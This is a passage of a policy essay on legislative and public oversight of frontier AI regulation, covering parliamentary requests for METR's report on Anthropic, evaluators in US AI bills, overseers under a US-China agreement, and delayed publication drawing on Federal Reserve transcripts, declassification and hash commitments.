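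On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White argued that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

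Byrne replied that day, under the same title (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to hide it from a parliamentary committee. He seems right, because the company's explanation concerns rival developers, not a few legislators reading in a locked room. Anthropic could reasonably ask about security first, since Byrne's committee, unlike the intelligence committee, does not normally handle secrets of this kind.

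Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little power to punish anyone who refuses, particularly a foreign company. The US Congress can enforce a subpoena through the courts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but urges Congress to see the full version and endorses a call to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators who got the documents by subpoena would still lack the eleven weeks that METR spent learning to interpret them, so they would benefit from questioning METR's staff in private too.

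### Evaluators in the American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.
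- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of FRONTIER already included independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

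Government evaluators would have the authority that METR lacks, and no company could make them leave. But they would work for the executive branch, so if a president had secretly exempted a company from an agreed limit, the evaluators who noticed would report to the president's appointees. Independent verifiers would be freer to disagree with the government but might depend on the companies for income. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic that would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Companies could not then pay for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wanted another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

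Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found certain kinds of imminent danger. Congress could ask for the same report at the same time. Requiring evaluators to send serious findings to named committees the same day they send them to the regulator would add almost no burden and would prevent officials from deciding when legislators find out. Routine findings could go to the committees every quarter, with a classified annex for details that would help a rival or a thief.

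Speed is also a problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could start work long before any of the bills became law, but the White House made this rule on its own and can drop it.

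### Overseers on both sides

An agreement between the United States and China would add a problem that METR and Anthropic did not have. The American government would hold secret data about Chinese facilities, and China would not want forty members of Congress to read it. Intelligence agencies already face this problem with friendly countries. Under the third-party rule, an agency that receives a foreign secret may not pass it on without the sender's permission, and some agencies have treated their own overseers as third parties. If an AI agreement copied this rule without an exception, each government could use the other's secrets as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

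From 2015, review bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's services exchanged data about suspected foreign fighters. They agreed on a common approach and compared methods and public conclusions, but did not show each other secret files. In 2018, they jointly warned that data now crossed borders more easily than oversight did. Their work shows that overseers can investigate in parallel without sharing secrets, but these were friendly democracies, so the example proves little about Washington and Beijing.

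American overseers could see everything about American data centres and every instruction, exemption and finding that American officials had issued. For Chinese facilities, they would usually need only the results of each check, the number of unexplained failures and what American officials did about them. If they suspected that officials were hiding a Chinese breach, a few of them could read the underlying data in a secure room, without taking copies. The agreement would have to name these people or their offices in advance, so that China could not object to them during a dispute. After reading the data, they could publish their conclusion and how sure they were of it, as the reviewers in Daley's proposal would.

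The added risk of a leak would be modest. If two countries each cleared 20 overseers, Grimes's estimated leak rates imply a chance of about 0.1 to 5 per cent that one of the 40 would expose a secret within five years. Politicians may leak more readily than the officials and doctors in Grimes's cases, so it is safer to plan around the higher figure. The countries could still reasonably start with fewer overseers and add more if the first group kept its secrets.

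China's overseers would not be independent in the same sense, because the legislature and the party's discipline inspectors both answer to the leadership. The leadership could use them to catch a ministry or company that was cheating, but they could not expose the leadership's own decisions. American legislators therefore could not treat a clean report from Beijing's overseers as evidence of compliance, and would have to rely on verification instead. They could still check their own side. If the two presidents had traded exemptions, each for a favoured company, American overseers would have the right to open the files on the American half of the bargain.

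## Publishing after a delay

Overseers with security clearance can examine a secret while it is still sensitive, but voters have to trust what the overseers tell them. Delayed disclosure lets voters read the record themselves later, by requiring officials to publish it after a fixed time or a specified event. The information stays secret while releasing it could do harm, and officials know from the start that people will one day read what they decided.

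Knowing that records will eventually be published restrains officials only if publication can still hurt them. Suppose an official would gain 2 units of political benefit by secretly exempting an ally's company from a training limit. The official would lose 5 units if the exemption came out while they were still in office, but only 1, in reputation, if it came out after they had left. If q is the chance that the official is still in office on publication day, the expected loss is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than 2 only if q is above 25 per cent. If such officials have a one in four chance of leaving in any year, 32 per cent are still in office after four years and 24 per cent after five. Publication would therefore deter the official if it were delayed by four years, but not by five.

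The Federal Reserve also waits five years to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. Economists have measured how its officials changed their behaviour once they knew that the public would read their words.

### How the Fed came to publish its transcripts

*A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Kansas City Fed, describes how the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, used to write a detailed account of each meeting and release it after five years. In 1975, a law student sued for quicker access. The chairman, Arthur Burns, feared more lawsuits, and in 1976 he persuaded his colleagues to stop writing the accounts. The shorter record that replaced them ran to 31 pages for the January 1977 meeting, compared with 123 pages for a meeting a year earlier.

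Burns also told staff to keep the transcripts they typed from tape recordings, in case the committee ever had to write the missing accounts. Many members did not know this. Nixon's tapes had recently helped end his presidency, and no official wanted to order government transcripts destroyed, so they piled up in locked drawers.

In October 1993, Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman and fierce critic of the Fed, asked members of the Federal Open Market Committee what records they kept of its meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress about the transcripts on 19 October. The National Archives had serious reservations about destroying them, and in November the committee agreed to release the existing transcripts five years after each meeting. It adopted the same rule for future meetings in early 1995.

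Several members had thought three years would be enough. According to Todd, the committee chose five years mainly because Greenspan and others thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. That is a poor way to choose a delay, because it isn't based on how long a discussion of interest rates stays sensitive.

The Fed releases its meeting transcripts a whole calendar year at a time, so the actual delay can reach six years. It published those for 2008, the year Lehman Brothers collapsed, in February 2014. Ben Bernanke, the chairman during the crisis, had left office three weeks earlier. When the Senate confirmed him for a second term in January 2010, senators could not yet read what he had said in the 2008 meetings.

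### How publication changed the meetings

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings would reduce the discussion to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economists could test this because most members of the policy committee believed until October 1993 that their words were private, and afterwards expected the public to read them.

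In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8 per cent of the time, but only 7.5 per cent of the official votes were dissents. The 11.8 per cent figure comes from a 2017 correction to the original article, which had given 28 per cent.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these data to compare the meetings before and after the change. In its model, publication can make members reluctant to disagree because they care about their careers. The paper finds that members voiced less dissent once they knew the transcripts would be published.

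*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) shows the size of the drop most clearly, using the same data without 1993. From 1989 to 1992, voting members spoke against the proposed rate in 48 of 325 cases, or 15 per cent. From 1994 to 1997, they did so in 27 of 320, or 8 per cent. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. Across both periods, members spoke against the proposed rate in 11.6 per cent of cases. This is close to Meade's corrected figure, so the mistake was probably in the original table and not in the data.

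Swank and colleagues doubt that members simply had less to argue about in the later years, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the second period and only five in the first. They suspect that the arguments moved to unrecorded informal meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled a real exchange of ideas among the governors the day before the committee met, without the regional presidents. The governors' spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5, while the presidents' fell only from 31 to 22.

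Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, are more positive about publication. They used software to count members' words, questions and numbers and to sort what members said into 40 topics. Their main sample covers the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts became known. They compared changes among members with little Fed experience with changes among veterans, because newcomers have more of a reputation still to make. The table shows their results for the part of the meeting in which members debate the interest rate.

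| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

The last column compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers also became slightly less likely than veterans to disagree with Greenspan. But in the earlier part of the meeting, when members present their views of the economy, newcomers used more data and raised topics their colleagues had not. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers had prepared more carefully.

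Both studies found some conformity. They differ in emphasis partly because Meade and Stasavage measured only dissent and so could not have noticed better preparation. Their comparison could also reflect other changes from the same years, such as President Bill Clinton's appointment of more academic economists. Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans, which removes changes that affected everyone but would miss conformity that was equally strong in both groups. When they applied this method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

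Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as conformity, because other members became more likely to take up the newcomers' topics. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans', depending on the measure. This is only indirect evidence of better decisions, since a committee can discuss a newcomer's topic and still set the wrong rate.

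*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members would recommend the right policy with and without publication. Publication improved recommendations overall, making them better in recessions but worse in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased seem to have held back their personal preferences for high or low rates. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a good reason not to treat a drop in dissent as proof of worse decisions.

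Officials who decide on exemptions from an AI training limit would probably react similarly: they would prepare better papers and argue less openly, and some would settle matters informally outside meetings. A five-year delay did not prevent this at the Fed, so a longer delay is not an obvious remedy. Requiring officials to keep minutes of every conversation in which they settle an exemption would help more, but it would be hard to enforce.

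### Naming the banks that borrowed

The Fed also lends to banks that run short of cash. It used to keep their names secret, arguing that if it published them, depositors would panic and banks would put off borrowing until it was too late. The fear of panic is realistic. In September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and queues formed outside its branches the next day.

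During the 2008 financial crisis, Bloomberg News asked the Fed for the names of its borrowers and sued when the Fed refused. Two courts ruled for Bloomberg. In March 2011, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by a group of large banks, and the Fed released the files. By then, the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 already required the Fed to name banks that use its regular lending, about two years after they borrow. Banks that borrowed this way when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 therefore stayed unnamed until 2025. The Fed publishes its total lending every week.

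Two years seems a sensible period, because by then a troubled bank has usually either recovered or failed. But legislators and shareholders may have to make decisions before the information is published. Congress wrote the Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, before it could see the full list of borrowers. In Britain, shareholders of Lloyds voted in November 2008 to take over another bank, HBOS, without knowing that secret loans from the Bank of England were keeping HBOS from failing. The Bank of England disclosed the loans a year later.

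For emergency lending programmes, the American law requires the Fed to name the borrowers one year after it closes the programme, rather than on a fixed date. An official could delay disclosure by keeping a programme open after lending has stopped, so the law treats a programme as closed 24 months after its last loan.

### Automatic declassification

Governments keep most secrets for much longer. Under President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order, American records of lasting historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. In Britain, departments must send records worth keeping to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old. A 2010 law reduced this limit from 30 years in stages.

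| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal period | 25 years | 20 years |
| Typical exemptions | Spies' identities, codes, current war plans | Security, foreign relations, personal information |
| Who approves a longer wait | A panel of officials from several agencies | A minister, with advice from an outside council |
| Known backlog | More than 400 million pages in 2009 | Hundreds of thousands of Foreign Office files in 2013 |

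American agencies can keep records exempt from automatic declassification secret for 50 years, and a few of those records for 75. Nuclear weapons designs fall under a separate law and are never declassified automatically. In Britain, a department can keep a file or send it to the archives with instructions to leave it closed, and the intelligence agencies keep most of theirs.

Even automatic declassification requires people to review records. A State Department file may contain a CIA secret, so reviewers read it before the deadline and, if it does, send it to the CIA, which has its own queue. Agencies employ far too few reviewers to keep up with the records they classify. After a record is declassified, someone still has to put it where the public can find it.

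The British rules also failed to reveal files that officials had hidden. In 2011, after Kenyans sued over torture under colonial rule, the Foreign Office admitted that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. Historians had not known where the files were. Before independence, colonial officials had burned many others to avoid embarrassing the government.

Neither country's normal delay before publication would be short enough for anyone to be held accountable for an AI agreement. A president who signed one in 2027 would have been out of office for about two decades by the time the American rule applied.

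### Dates, events and extensions

If publication is due on a fixed date, anyone can tell whether officials have missed it. A named event can better match how long the information stays sensitive. For example, the layout of a data centre stops being sensitive when the data centre closes. But officials often control the event, such as the closure of a lending programme. The safest rule requires publication on a fixed date or when a named event occurs, whichever comes first.

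Whoever made a decision has the strongest reason to keep it secret for longer, so somebody else should approve any extension. In an AI agreement, the cleared overseers could extend secrecy for one record at a time, for at most six months, and announce each extension without revealing what the record contains. If they made no decision, the record would be published. If publication needed approval instead, officials could keep a record secret by never acting on the request.

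Some information can come out immediately. Since February 1994, the Fed has announced changes in interest rates straight after its meetings. It now publishes the minutes after three weeks and the transcript years later. People can therefore react to the decision at once, but have to wait to learn who argued for what.

A delay also gives officials time to destroy the record, or a reason not to make one. Burns could stop the Fed's detailed accounts because no law required them. A law on AI exemptions could make them take effect only after officials have written down the reasons and sent copies to the National Archives and the overseers. An agreement between rivals adds some protection, because an American official who destroyed a message to Beijing could not destroy China's copy. That would not help if Washington had never told China about the exemption.

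Officials can also alter a text before publishing it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, staff have lightly edited speakers' words to make them easier to follow, starting with the 1994 meetings. The editing is probably harmless, but readers can't check.

### Sealing a text with a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment lets officials keep a text secret now and prove later that they have not changed it. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Inspectors could take the same kind of fingerprint of data-centre traffic.

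Suppose officials approve this sentence on 1 March 2029: "Company A may exceed the training limit until 1 June." They add a long random number to the end, compute the hash of the whole text and publish only the hash. Six months later, they release the sentence and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one. If an official had changed "June" to "September" in the meantime, the hashes would not match.

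The random number prevents guessing. With six possible companies and 365 possible dates, the sentence has only 2,190 possible versions. A journalist or a spy could instantly compute the hash of every version and see which one matched. Attaching a long enough random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

A commitment does not force anyone to publish. Officials could refuse to release the text or claim to have lost it, and nobody could reconstruct it from the hash, though people would at least know that something was missing. A commitment also can't show that the text was honest when it was sealed. Officials could seal two versions and later open the more flattering one, so the rules should allow only one numbered hash for each decision.

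Officials could make release more likely by encrypting a copy of the text and splitting the key among five holders, such as a court, the National Archives and committees of Congress. Any three could open the copy together. If each holder independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaking its part of the key, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 0.1 per cent. Three holders could still block publication by refusing to cooperate, but a president who wanted this would have to persuade three institutions instead of one.

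Commitments that have to last for years also depend on the hash method staying secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which cryptography their unreleased models weakened, so publishing two hashes of each text, made by different methods, would be sensible.

### A schedule for an AI agreement

Technical secrets about AI probably lose their value faster than most diplomatic secrets, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Suppose that a detail about a company's training methods loses half its value to competitors every four months. An eighth of the value would be left after one year, and about one part in 33,000 after five years, which is the Fed's delay. The location of a power line into a data centre does not lose its value this way, so a single delay for everything would be too long for some facts and too short for others.

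| Record | Published at once | Published later | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Every rule that binds companies | Plans for a surprise halt | When the halt begins, or after 90 days |
| Exemptions | The number granted and a hash of each | The company and the reasons | Six months |
| Site lists | Totals for each country, and the town and owner of civilian sites | Chip counts, layouts and military sites | One year after closure, or ten years |
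| Inspection results | Quarterly totals of checks and failures | Results for each site | One year |
| Breaches | Confirmed findings, within 30 days | The evidence, except for its sources | Two years |

Companies cannot follow rules they have not seen, so governments can delay publishing only the plan for a surprise halt. Ninety days gives them time to prepare the halt. If they have not ordered it by then, they should have to publish the plan or abandon it.

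Publishing exemptions after six months protects a company's plans for its next model while leaving most presidents in office to answer questions. If a president who took office in January 2029 granted an exemption that March, voters would read about it in September. Under the Fed's practice of releasing a whole year's records together about five years later, they would wait until about January 2035. By then the president would have left office or be serving a second and final term.

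A president could still get around this by granting a favour in June of an election year, since it wouldn't be published until December. Congress could require officials to publish every outstanding exemption by 1 October in those years. The cleared overseers would be the only check on exemptions granted in the last few weeks before the vote.

**Site lists** need the longest delay because buildings don't move, so a detailed list remains useful to an attacker for years. The town and owner of a large civilian data centre are usually already public, so there is little reason to withhold them. Ten years is a guess at how long a layout stays useful. Overseers could extend the delay for a site that was still running much the same equipment.

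A one-year delay in publishing inspection results should be long enough for most commercial secrets to lose their value, if the four-month estimate is roughly right. It is also short enough for outside experts to notice a pattern, such as a site that keeps failing the same check, while the agreement is in force. Before publication, inspectors would remove anything that revealed how they choose which records to examine.

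Publishing a finding of a breach after 30 days is soon enough to damage the cheat's reputation, though the two governments would have to act much sooner to stop the cheating. Under the MIRI draft, either power could block a formal finding, so the countdown to publication also needs a starting point that neither controls. Inspectors could publish any case they had investigated for 90 days without finding an innocent explanation, and label it as unresolved. This would sometimes embarrass an innocent company, so companies should be able to publish a reply alongside the case.

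Publication of the evidence can wait two years, so that inspectors have time to finish related cases. The names of spies and whistleblowers should stay secret for much longer, in some cases until they die.

The publication schedule would have to be part of the agreement. American declassification rules allow a record to stay secret beyond 25 years if its release would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Without an agreed schedule, a Chinese objection could therefore hold up files about Chinese data centres for decades. If China refused any schedule, the United States could still apply one to its own exemptions and civilian sites. This would tell American voters a good deal while revealing little that China did not already know.
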